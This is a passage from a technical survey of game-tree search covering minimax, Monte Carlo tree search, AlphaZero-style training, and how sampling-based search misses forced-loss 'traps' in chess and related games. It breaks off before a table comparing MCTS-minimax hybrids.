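# When learned judgement without lookahead fails in environments full of traps

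## Value estimates, policies and lookahead search

Sequential decision-making means choosing a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Examples include playing chess, driving a car and administering a computer network. A program can use lookahead, working out the consequences of candidate actions step by step before choosing one. It can also act directly on the output of a trained neural network, which returns a judgement of the situation in one pass. Most strong game-playing programs combine the two, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to their play.

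### States, game trees and exact values

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. For chess, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, included the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because the rules can end a game based on that number. An action leads from one state to another. A game tree has the current state at its root, a branch for every legal move, and then a branch for every reply to each of those moves. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies.

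Chess has no chance or hidden information, so every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw under perfect play. In principle, a program could find out which by following every line to its end and working backwards. But Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 lines. At one line per microsecond, a program would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A prepared dictionary of positions is also impractical, since it would need about 10^43 entries.

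A few games can be played perfectly without deep lookahead. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes shows whether the player to move is winning. Shannon pointed out that a machine with such an exact formula can apply it to each position it can reach in one move, choose the best, and never turn a winning position into a losing one. So deep lookahead helps in chess only because the available judgements of positions are inexact.

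### Value estimates and policies

An inexact judgement of this kind is a value estimate, a number predicting how well things will turn out from a given state. Shannon wrote one by hand that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, compares the two sides' totals, and adjusts slightly for weak pawns and the number of legal moves. He said it only works in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black takes the queen back one ply later.

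A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, to take in a state. In the standard notation, used by Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, π(a|s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s, V^π(s) is the mean reward from following π from s onwards, and Q^π(s,a) is the mean reward from taking a first and following π after that. Where rewards arrive along the way, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks each one for every step of delay. The superscript π matters because a state's value depends on the policy followed from there. A position with a single winning continuation is worth much more to a player who will find it than to one who won't.

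### Paying for computation in advance

Amortising a computation means spreading it over many uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces this sense of the word to variational inference, a family of methods for fitting probability models, where researchers had to solve similar optimisation problems repeatedly and began training networks to predict the solutions. In one example, a network handles a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. A policy network similarly predicts what to do next. Its output is an amortised estimate because training did the computation in advance, so each use takes only one network pass.

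Amos separates fully amortised models, which go straight from problem to answer and never evaluate the objective after training, from semi-amortised ones, which still evaluate it, typically over several rounds of improvement. A chess network that outputs a move directly from the board, without trying it out, is fully amortised. Amos also notes that these methods usually assume that the right answer changes smoothly as the problem changes. That is often reasonable for the torque on a robot's joint, but much less so for chess, where shifting one pawn by one square can turn the best move into a losing one.

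The alternative is online computation, which is done at the moment of choice for the current state. Training and online computation can replace each other to a surprising degree. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect its two edges of the board with a chain of stones. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in computation during play at equal strength, until the search had shrunk to a single state. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take less computation during play than in training, and on reflection attributed the difference to the fact that a search has to get only one position right, while training has to serve the whole distribution of positions. The exchange rate is based on Elo ratings, which predict how often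 the stronger of two players wins. Because ratings summarise many games, two programs with equal ratings may still go wrong in different positions.

The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for keeping some online computation. A search computes the action anew for each state, so it can adapt to states unlike those in training and correct errors in the policy.

### From a policy's top move to minimax

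A program can choose a move with the least computation by running a policy network once and playing the most probable move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built this kind of player and two similar ones in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, score every legal move in positions from 10 million online chess games, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion scores and took about 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained three kinds of network to reproduce the results. The first predicts Stockfish's preferred move. The second predicts the value of a state, so the program runs it on the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The third predicts the value of a move from the state and the move together.

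All three players are searchless, meaning they choose moves from network outputs without a search tree. The state-value player does step one ply forward, because it needs the rules to generate the next positions, but it compares those positions without considering any replies.

Minimax is a search that assumes each side picks its best move, so it passes the best or worst value back up the tree rather than an average. The program applies its value estimate wherever the search stops before the end of the game, a step called leaf evaluation. Shannon illustrated the method with a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. In the table, the results for White's three moves (+1, −7 and −6) are Shannon's, and the other estimates are invented. Positive numbers favour White.

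| White's move | Estimate right after the move | Estimates after Black's three replies | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1, +2, +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B | +4 | −7, +8, +8 | −7 | +3 |
| C | 0 | −6, 0, +3 | −6 | −1 |

A one-ply comparison picks B, which it values at +4. Minimax assumes that Black will find the reply worth −7, so it values B at −7 and picks A, which guarantees +1. Averaging over Black's replies would also pick B. For a deeper search, the program repeats the procedure from the bottom of the tree up, taking the lowest value wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

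Minimax still depends on the value estimate, but applies it at the leaves of the search tree instead of at the root. An error at a leaf can still carry back to the root. Practical engines use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that provably cannot change the result. They also run a short extra search to play out pending captures before evaluating a leaf, which avoids the problem in Shannon's example of a half-finished exchange of queens.

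### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a selective tree by repeated trials and averages their results. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced its classic version, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). UCT builds on the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must choose between playing the one with the best record so far and trying one whose record is still short. It treats every state in the tree as such a problem, with the actions as the machines.

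Each trial begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, and in each state s it takes the action a with the highest score:

r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( ln n(s) / n(s,a) )

Here n(s) is the number of earlier trials that passed through s, n(s,a) is the number of those that took action a, and r(s,a) is the sum of their rewards. The first term is the average reward for a so far. The second term, in which ln is the natural logarithm, is large for actions with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. The programmer sets the constant c, which determines the weight of exploration relative to past results. In a two-player game, the program also flips the sign of the rewards on alternate plies, so that it selects moves for the opponent that are good for the opponent.

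Suppose a search has run 100 trials from a state. It tried action a 80 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and action b 20 times, with an average of 0.50. With c = 1, the scores are about 0.84 for a and 0.98 for b, so the search tries b next despite its lower average. If b's average stays at 0.50, the search keeps choosing b until b has had about 40 trials, and then returns to a.

The next step is evaluation, in which the program adds a state that is not yet in the tree when a trial reaches it, and estimates its value. Early versions did this with a playout, which means they played on from that state to the end of the game, with random moves if nothing better was available, and used the result. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, list a handwritten formula and a neural network as other options. If the game is already over in that state, the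 program uses the true result.

The last step is backing up, in which the program goes back along the trial's path and updates each state's record. If a state had an average of Q after n trials and the new result is R, its average becomes (nQ + R) / (n + 1). The next trial then starts from the root. When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the highest average or, in many later versions, the one visited in the most trials.

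Move B in the table shows how an average can still reach the right answer. One trial of each of Black's replies gives B an average of +3. But selection at Black's turn steers later trials towards the reply that is best for Black, and if 28 of 30 trials go there, B's average falls to −6. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of a wrong choice at the root goes to zero as the number of trials grows. In their experiments on artificial game trees, plain random sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate, while UCT converged on the correct move with about as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta needed, so the selection rule matters a great deal. The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many trials, though, which no program reaches. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a later result by Coquelin and Munos that in the worst case the time to converge can grow faster than exponentially with the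 depth of the tree.

### AlphaZero-style training

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, joins network and search in a loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs for a position s: a probability p(a) for each move, which is a policy, and a predicted game result v, which is a value estimate. The search uses both. The number v takes the place of playouts at the leaves, and p directs selection. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, give the selection rule in a short primer. In the notation used above, the program takes the action with the highest

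Q(s,a) + c · p(a) · √n(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the average result of a so far. A move to which the network gives almost no probability gets few trials, however good it may be.

For training, AlphaZero plays against itself with 800 trials per move. After each search the program records m(a), the share of visits that went to each move a at the root, and at the end of the game it records the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

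(z − v)² − Σ m(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards actual results, and the second pulls the policy towards the visit counts of the search. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which supply better targets, and so on. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, who used the same loop for the earlier program AlphaGo Zero, describe the search as a "policy improvement operator", because its visit shares usually favour much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities do.

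The games that supply z are between players who search, so v estimates the outcome when a searching player continues the game. If search is removed, v estimates the prospects of a stronger player than the one now choosing the moves.

The AlphaZero paper also argues for averaging, on the grounds that a neural network's occasional spurious errors cancel in an average over many leaves, whereas minimax carries the largest of them to the root. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. This shows that combining a neural network with averaging works, but the match cannot isolate averaging as the reason. Averaging also dilutes the evaluation of a single leaf that happens to be right.

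Anthony and colleagues trained a Hex network on the visit shares of an MCTS player that ran 10,000 trials per move. Without any search, the network then played about evenly with that player, winning 87 of 162 games. This was a modest standard, because the MCTS player used random playouts and no network. When the same network guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original player. Deep search may not be necessary to produce good training targets. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that trees only two steps deep during training gave reasonable performance even in Go and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A gap remains at the top level, where AlphaGo Zero's network without search rated some 2,100 Elo points below the full program.

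Search takes time, though, which is one reason to leave it out. Muppidi and colleagues studied games in which the world moves on while the program deliberates. Their policy network runs in about two milliseconds. In a timed version of Go, going from 16 to 96 trials per move raised the average score against the other search budgets from 0.31 to 0.78, but every trial used up time on the player's clock. Letting the planner overrule the policy also doesn't always help. *Second Thoughts* (2026) tested a rule for deciding when a planned action should replace the policy's choice. Success on precision manipulation tasks was 32% when planning ran without such a rule and 53% with it. So there are good reasons to act on the network's output alone, at least some of the time, even though the network, as Muppidi and colleagues put it, "never actually checks". If a network has absorbed the results of search,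 when is it unsafe to leave the search out?

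## What counts as a trap, and how common traps are

Leaving out search is most dangerous where one wrong move lets the opponent force a win. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) called the state after such a move a "search trap". They wanted to explain why UCT did so well in Go and so badly in chess, and suspected that it overlooks these traps.

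### States at risk and level-k traps

They define a player as at risk in a state if there is a move m after which the opponent has a k-move winning strategy, meaning one that wins however the player replies. The state after m is a level-k search trap. The quickest example in chess starts with White moving a pawn to f3 and Black moving a pawn to e5. White is now at risk, because advancing the g-pawn two squares lets Black's queen give checkmate at once. The position after that pawn move is a level-1 trap.

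The verbal definition of a level-k trap lists only the winner's own actions, so a 3-move strategy would take five plies, counting the loser's two replies. In the experiments, though, k is a number of plies. Ramanujan and colleagues note that a minimax search of depth k + 1 finds a level-k trap, with one ply for the mistake and k for the forced win. Baier and Winands, in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, also describe the winning strategy as "at most k plies deep". In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins. Every level-3 trap is also a level-5 trap. Only odd levels add new traps, since the winner makes both the first and the last move.

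The definition is broad. It requires only that at least one move loses, so a position where one move in thirty is fatal counts the same as a position where only one is safe. Taken literally, it also covers lost positions, where every move allows a quick defeat. Losing from there is no longer a mistake, so the cases that matter are those in which the player had a better move.

### Soft traps, dead ends and irreversible actions

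Many bad moves in chess lose a rook but not the game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) calls the resulting states soft traps. A state is a soft trap if the opponent can gain at least a threshold Δ, as measured by a value estimate h, within k moves. In the paper's example, Black is in check and a two-ply minimax search recommends moving the king to the corner. White then advances a pawn, leaving Black's rook with no escape. Black can delay with bishop checks, but at best gives up a queen and a rook for White's queen. An eight-ply search instead finds a pawn move that prevents this loss.

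Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% contained at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply searches gave significantly different values for the best move. This figure is a share of games, so it isn't comparable with a share of positions. It also depends on h, which can be wrong.

A dead end is a state from which the player can no longer reach the goal, whatever anyone does. A king and bishop can't checkmate a lone king, so a player who needs to win and exchanges into that ending has reached a dead end. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) generated 52,234 positions from this ending, all of them draws. The ending isn't a trap, because the opponent can't win either. Dead ends can also occur without an opponent, and are a standard concern in planning research.

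An action is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state. In chess, every capture is irreversible, and so is every pawn move, because pawns never move backwards. Most of these moves do no harm, and a winning player often depends on them. Lichess' *Op1*, an article about tables of solved chess endings, points out that the number of pieces to capture and pawns to promote is limited. A player who keeps converting one winning ending into a simpler one must therefore reach checkmate eventually.

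### A forced loss that nobody can find

Some forced losses are too deep for any human opponent to exploit. Computers have solved all chess endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, by working backwards from checkmate, and stored the results in tables called tablebases. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports a forced mate in 549 moves from one seven-piece position, and a win in 584 found by searching eight-piece endings without pawns. A player who allows the mate in 549 has technically fallen into a level-1,097 trap.

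In principle, every chess position is a win for one side or a draw, so without a limit on k, any move into a lost position would lead to a trap. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore count a trap as dangerous only if the opponent can find the win with a reasonable amount of computation, and they concentrate on levels 3 to 7.

A game from the Estonian team championship in February 2026 shows how much depends on the opponent. In *A Game That Outlasted the Day*, Golubenko (2026) describes playing Black with a queen and a pawn against a queen, convinced that the ending was a win. For the last part of the account, *A Game That Outlasted the Day (3)* (2026), Golubenko checked the ending against a tablebase. It was a draw from move 88 to move 149, except at moves 125 and 126, after White missed the only saving move and allowed a mate in 47 (a level-93 trap). Black didn't see the mate, and the position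 became a draw again. By move 228 Black had another forced mate, in 39, but hadn't found it when the arbiter stopped the game because 75 moves had passed without a capture or a pawn move.

White's mistake at move 125 led to a theoretically lost position but did no harm in the actual game. Against a program with a tablebase, White would have lost. The same state can therefore be a trap against one opponent and only a lost position against another, so a player's results against weak opponents are poor evidence of how many lost positions that player enters. The mistake also wasn't obviously irreversible, since White had only a king and a queen, and both can move back to where they came from.

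### How often traps occur

Ramanujan and colleagues counted traps in chess positions from 200 grandmaster games and 200 semi-random games. In the semi-random games, each move was random with probability 1/3 and otherwise followed GNU Chess's evaluation formula. They took the position after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies and looked for traps at levels 1, 3 and 5. They also checked level 7 for the semi-random positions at plies 15 and 31.

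Roughly 7–10% of the semi-random positions contained a trap at ply 31, and as many as 15% did at ply 47. Traps were less common in grandmaster positions, but about 12% contained one at ply 47. That is about 24 positions out of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 17%. If about a tenth of positions are at risk, a player who makes 40 moves will face around four of them in a game. Many of these must be easy for a grandmaster to handle, since a position counts even if the only danger is a mate in one that any club player would notice. But the count leaves out soft traps and any traps deeper than the levels checked.

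They expected very few shallow traps in Go. A chess game can end suddenly because the result depends on the king, and so on a small part of the board. In Go the players compare total territory, so it is hard to see how one line of play could end abruptly while another continued for dozens of moves.

They gave no counts for Go, but Baier and Winands measured trap density in four smaller games, and the results fit the explanation. They had an MCTS program play 1,000 games of each against itself and checked every position for traps up to level 3. Traps were most common in Catch the Lion, a miniature form of Japanese chess on a 3×4 board, where capturing the opponent's lion wins. Breakthrough, in which a player wins by getting one piece across the board, ranked second, and Connect-4 third. In Othello, where the players usually fill the board and then count discs, traps appeared only near the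 end of the game.

The argument about Go depends on requiring an actual win within k plies. A player can lose a large group of Go stones by force long before the game ends. Under this definition, such a loss is a soft trap at most, even if it decides the game. Attackers have since beaten strong Go programs with forced captures of this kind.

### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a family of artificial games, called critical win-loss games, in which the experimenter directly sets the share of available moves that are bad. Counting states at risk doesn't measure this share. The games have no draws, so each state has a true value of +1 if the first player wins with best play and −1 if the second player does.

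If the player to move has already lost, the state is a forced node, and every move leads to another lost state. If the player to move is winning, it is a choice node. There the generator picks one move at random as the designated best move, which always keeps the win. Each of the other moves throws the win away with probability ρ, the critical rate. The same rule applies to both players throughout the tree. With b legal moves, the average share of moves that keep the win is

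1 − ρ + ρ/b

For b = 30, this gives about 27 safe moves when ρ is 0.1 and about 4 when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 1, only the designated move is safe.

Since the generator assigns values from the root downwards, it has the true value of every state without any search. It needs to create only the parts of the tree that a search visits, so the games can be as large as the experimenter likes. Nguyen and Ramanujan rejected an earlier model with these advantages because it was too easy. A one-ply comparison based on enough random playouts chose the right move almost every time.

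The critical rate doesn't depend on how quickly the opponent can win. A move that throws away a winning position may allow mate in two or a win that takes another hundred plies. A position can therefore have a ρ close to 1 and contain no shallow traps, so high critical rates in chess would be compatible with a trap count of only 12%.

### Critical rates measured in chess

To measure ρ in chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions at plies 10 and 36. They generated the positions either by playing random legal moves or by choosing at random among the top three moves from a 10-ply Stockfish 13 search, which gave four sets of about 20,000 positions each. They scored each position with a 20-ply Stockfish search and the position after each legal move with a 19-ply search, keeping only the sign of the score. The estimate of ρ is the number of moves that flip the sign, divided by b − 1. For example,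 if a winning player has 31 legal moves and 27 of them flip the sign, the estimate is 27/30, or 0.9.

About 40–50% of the sampled positions had a critical rate above 0.9. By ply 36, most positions had rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest that one could divide the chess tree into two very different kinds of subgame, in effect forgiving and unforgiving ones.

The 40–50% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how often a move throws away a win, because the formula keeps only the sign of the score and so ignores draws. Suppose Stockfish scores a drawn position at +0.1 for the player to move, and most moves change that to −0.1. The formula counts these moves as throwing away a win, though the game is still a draw. Stockfish's "contempt" setting, which Nguyen and Ramanujan list as 24, may have made this worse. In versions from that period, it gave a small bonus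 to the side to move at the start of a search, to discourage draws. The bonus would go to the player before the move and to the opponent after it, so in an even position almost any move could flip the sign. This could also explain part of the split, since even positions would tend to land above 0.9 and positions with a large advantage below 0.1.

Nguyen and Ramanujan accept that a deep search is an imperfect substitute for the true value, but they consider it reasonable because people routinely analyse games this way. However, a 20-ply search doesn't examine every line to 20 plies, because Stockfish searches moves that look unpromising less deeply. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position with a forced mate 30 plies deep. The engine reached a nominal depth of 37 before it found the winning move. The solution includes a knight sacrifice,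 which probably looked unpromising.

### Checking against exact results

Tablebases avoid these problems, but only for endings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used them to study human mistakes in positions with at most six pieces. It defined a blunder as a move that worsens the result under perfect play, from a win to a draw or from a draw to a loss, and left out lost positions, where no blunder is possible. The data included 24.6 million positions from amateur games, mostly very fast ones, and 880,000 from grandmaster games.

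They also found two common kinds of position: those with exactly one blunder, and those with exactly one correct move. So, at least in endings, the split between forgiving and unforgiving positions is not just a product of engine scoring. A single correct move can be very hard to identify. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Black had only one drawing move at move 66, and according to Lichess, establishing this convincingly took about thirty years. The 40–50% figure can't be checked against complete endgame tables, because positions at plies 10 and 36 usually have far too many pieces for such tables. Lichess now covers about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games, but describes complete eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon".

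Anderson and colleagues also measured how the share of bad moves affects actual mistakes. They call this share the blunder potential, β, and it is nearly the same quantity as ρ, except that it also applies to drawn positions and divides by all the legal moves. A simple model fits the data fairly well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, which gives a blunder rate of

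β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for amateurs and 100 for grandmasters. The formula then gives these rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateur blunder rate | Grandmaster blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased mistakes more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the moves were bad than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were bad.

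## Why sampling-based search misses traps that minimax finds

A minimax search of depth k + 1 finds every level-k trap. UCT would also find them eventually, but within a practical search budget it can value a lost position almost as highly as a good one.

### UCT's values for trap moves

Ramanujan and colleagues tested this on chess positions with traps at levels 1, 3, 5 and 7. They gave UCT about as many nodes as minimax needs to find the trap, and set the exploration constant c to 0.4, which had worked best for them. Values ran from −1 to +1, so a move into a trap should score close to −1. The table shows one position per level. For each position, a 7-ply minimax search with GNU Chess's evaluation formula chose a move, and the minimax column gives UCT's value for that move.

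| Trap level | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

At level 5, a move that loses by force scored only 0.01 below the best move. UCT ranked the trap move last of the three in every position, so it would have avoided all four traps. But the margins at levels 5 and 7 are so small that a little noise could reverse the ranking. Ramanujan and colleagues add that a program that barely distinguishes a good move from a forced loss will probably do even worse with soft traps, where the damage is smaller.

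UCT might have stopped favouring the trap move early and given it too few trials. To rule this out, another experiment started the search in the trap state itself, so that every trial passed through it. At level 3, UCT found the forced win, and its estimate of the state's value fell quickly to −1. At levels 5 and 7, the estimate stayed above −0.15, even with ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. Individual runs varied at level 7, where some found the win after about five times minimax's effort and several never did.

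UCT spent much of its effort on positions deeper than the trap, which minimax would not have needed to examine to find the forced win. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies down. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time below the seventh ply and sometimes searched as deep as 20 plies.

UCT can beat minimax, though, when neither has any knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this in their companion paper on sampling methods, where minimax had to score each unfinished leaf with a single random playout. With roughly equal numbers of nodes, UCT scored 94% against a four-ply minimax search and 96% against a six-ply one. Single playouts are very noisy, and minimax selects the most extreme of them, whereas UCT averages out the noise.

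They then gave both programs GNU Chess's evaluation formula. With the formula, UCT running 100 trials beat UCT running 10,000 trials with random playouts. Yet even with 50,000 trials, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search, which examines around 1,000 positions. So a lack of good evaluations can't be the main reason for UCT's poor results in chess.

### How an average hides a winning reply

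Suppose a move leaves the opponent 30 replies. One wins outright, and the other 29 leave the player slightly ahead, at +0.1. The average is (29 × 0.1 − 1) / 30, or about +0.06, while the minimum is −1. A program that weighted all replies equally would prefer this move to a safe one worth +0.05.

UCT quickly corrects the error in this example. With c = 0.4, after the first 30 trials it selects only the winning reply for a long time, and after 300 trials the average has fallen to about −0.89.

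Now suppose the win lies two plies deeper. Instead of ending the game, the opponent's first move leads to a position that evaluates at +0.1, like those after the other 29 replies, so the search doesn't favour it. If the search spreads its trials evenly over 30 moves at each ply, it needs 27,000 trials to reach every position three plies down once, and 24 million to reach every position five plies down. Real forced wins are often easier to find, because many consist of checks, which leave the defender few legal replies.

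The search must also find a winning reply to every defence, since the opponent has a forced win only if all of them fail. As long as one defence still looks good, selection at the player's turn sends trials there and the position keeps its high value. Ramanujan and colleagues studied this in artificial trees with two moves per position. A player with a win d plies deep has to find the right continuation in 2^(d/2) places, because the other side can choose either of two moves at each of its turns. In their experiments, the number of trials UCT needed to reach a decisive choice grew by a factor of about 2.4 for every two plies of extra depth. Someone planning without an opponent can settle on the first good line.

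Even after the search has found the refutation, the earlier trials still count. Seen from the winning side, if n trials have averaged q and every later trial returns +1, raising the average to a target τ takes

n · (τ − q) / (1 − τ)

more trials. Take a trap move that has had 1,000 trials with an average of +0.1 for the player, which is −0.1 for the opponent. Bringing the player's average down to 0 takes 100 straight losses, and bringing it down to −0.9 takes 10,000. The first of these may be enough to change the choice of move. But if the clock runs out before then, the program plays into the trap even though it has already seen the refutation.

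In one of their experiments, a 20-ply tree had a trap on one side, and the leaves on that side looked better, averaging 0.5 against 0 on the sound side. When the first samples also favoured the trap and the sound side had a shallow win, UCT converged after about 148 trials if the opponent's winning strategy was also shallow, and after about 3,800 if it was deep.

### The averaging problem in critical win-loss games

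An average can hide a mistake even when every evaluation is correct. The critical win-loss games of Nguyen and Ramanujan make it possible to calculate by how much. Let k stand for 1 − ρ + ρ/b, the average share of a winning player's b moves that keep the win, and let f(n) be the share of positions n plies below some starting state that are won for the first player. If the first player is to move, a share k of the moves from won positions keep the win, and lost positions stay lost:

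f(n+1) = k · f(n)

If the opponent is to move, the same rule applies to the opponent's share of wins, 1 − f(n). This gives

f(n+1) = k · f(n) + 1 − k

Now compare a won starting state, where f(0) = 1, with a lost one, where f(0) = 0. Both follow the same two equations, and the constant 1 − k cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between them therefore shrinks by a factor of k at every ply, and after 2d plies it is

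k^(2d)

With the first player to move at the start, the full solution is f(2d) = k^(2d) · f(0) + (1 − k^(2d)) / (1 + k). Nguyen and Ramanujan's appendix mistakenly prints the second exponent as 2d + 2. At d = 0, that would make the share of won positions 2 − k, which is more than 1 whenever ρ is above zero. Both versions have the same limit for large d, 1/(1 + k).

The table gives the difference in the share of won positions below a won state and a lost one.

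| Critical rate ρ | 2 moves, 2 plies down | 2 moves, 10 plies down | 30 moves, 2 plies down | 30 moves, 10 plies down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 10^−15 |

With two moves per position, about four random samples from ten plies below each state are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors when ρ = 0.1, but it takes nearly two million when ρ = 1. When most moves are mistakes, the winning side changes so often in random continuations that the positions ten plies later give almost no information about who was winning at the start. Minimax, given the same correct values, returns the right answer at any depth.

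This calculation assumes that the search samples all moves evenly, which UCT normally doesn't. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT will sample evenly over N trials if c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)). For 1,000 trials that is about 8,500, far above ordinary settings, although in their experiments UCT got worse with more search at much lower values of c. At ordinary settings, UCT concentrates on the better replies and does better than the formula suggests. But it can only concentrate on those replies after the search has distinguished them from the rest, which happens late in a deep trap.

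### Optimistic moves and the worst case

Finnsson and Björnsson's *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance* examines a closely related weakness involving optimistic moves, which achieve a great deal unless the opponent sees the immediate refutation. The test position comes from a variant of Breakthrough with walls on the board. White can win by advancing a pawn in the middle. White can also push a pawn on the left, which threatens to win against every reply except one capture. After that capture, Black's capturing pawn reaches White's home row in five more moves, so the push gives Black a forced win 11 plies long.

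They ran the search 1,000 times for each budget and varied the number of middle pawns, which changes how many other moves share the search's trials. With one middle pawn per side, MCTS always chose a winning move at the smallest budget, 500,000 node expansions. With two, it chose the losing push 989 times at 1 million expansions but only once at 2.5 million. With four, it never found a winning move at 10 million but usually did at 25 million. With six, it found one in only 9 of 1,000 runs at 50 million.

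By that point the six-pawn searches no longer chose the losing push. Instead they chose a move that stopped a similar push by Black on the other side of the board, which White could have ignored. An optimistic move can therefore also mislead a search on defence, by making a harmless threat look serious.

UCT is much slower still in the theoretical worst case. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a single-player problem with D steps, where the player can stop or continue at each step. With D = 20, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. The prospects look worse with each step until the last, so UCT keeps returning to the early exits.

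Coquelin and Munos show that if UCT needs m visits to one state on the best path before it finds the full reward, it needs at least exp(m / (2D²)) visits to the state before it. For D = 20, if UCT needs 10,000 visits to one state, it needs at least about 270,000 to the previous one and more than 10^145 to the one before that. They conclude that the total time grows like D − 1 nested exponentials. That count is somewhat too high, because the bound is barely above one visit when m is small, but the total still grows extremely fast if the path is long enough.

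They also give a figure of at least 10^156,837 trials for D = 20, for a variant of UCT with more exploration, but the derivation contains an error. It squares a quantity repeatedly, so the exponents should add as 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, but it adds them as 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. With the correct sum, the bound is far too weak to support the figure.

It is unclear how much this worst case matters for games. Coquelin and Munos say the result extends directly to minimax problems. Nguyen and Ramanujan object that a winning strategy in a two-player game must survive every reply, so each side has exponentially many winning leaves, which rules out a single good leaf hidden among bad ones. The example is probably more relevant to planning without an opponent, where a long, unpromising sequence of actions may be the only way to a goal.

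As one remedy, Coquelin and Munos propose a larger exploration bonus near the root. This gives a much better worst-case guarantee, but the search then samples both actions almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with D, even if one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones.

### Combining MCTS with minimax

UCT and minimax fail in different places, so a program can use each where it works best. In *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, Ramanujan and Selman (2011) studied Mancala, a game of moving seeds between pits, because both searches play it well with little tuning. UCT made better decisions than minimax in parts of the tree where few positions end the game. These parts have few shallow traps for a sampling search to miss. Ramanujan and Selman built a hybrid search that exploits UCT's advantage there.

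A simpler repair is to stop averaging results that are certain. Baier and Winands describe the MCTS-Solver extension, which marks a move as a proven loss if the opponent has a winning reply, and as a proven win if all the opponent's replies lose. The program passes these results up the tree in place of averages and stops running trials on proven moves. In the example with 30 replies, a single visit to the winning reply would prove the move a loss. But MCTS-Solver still has to reach the end of the game inside its tree, so it doesn't help the search find a deep refutation.

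Baier and Winands therefore added small minimax searches to MCTS-Solver. These searches used no evaluation formula, so they could detect only forced wins and losses. The researchers tried them in three places: when choosing moves in the playouts, when selecting moves within the tree, and when backing up a proven result. The table shows how often the best version of each hybrid beat plain MCTS-Solver over 5,000 games, with one second per move. The types of game are listed in order of trap density, highest first.

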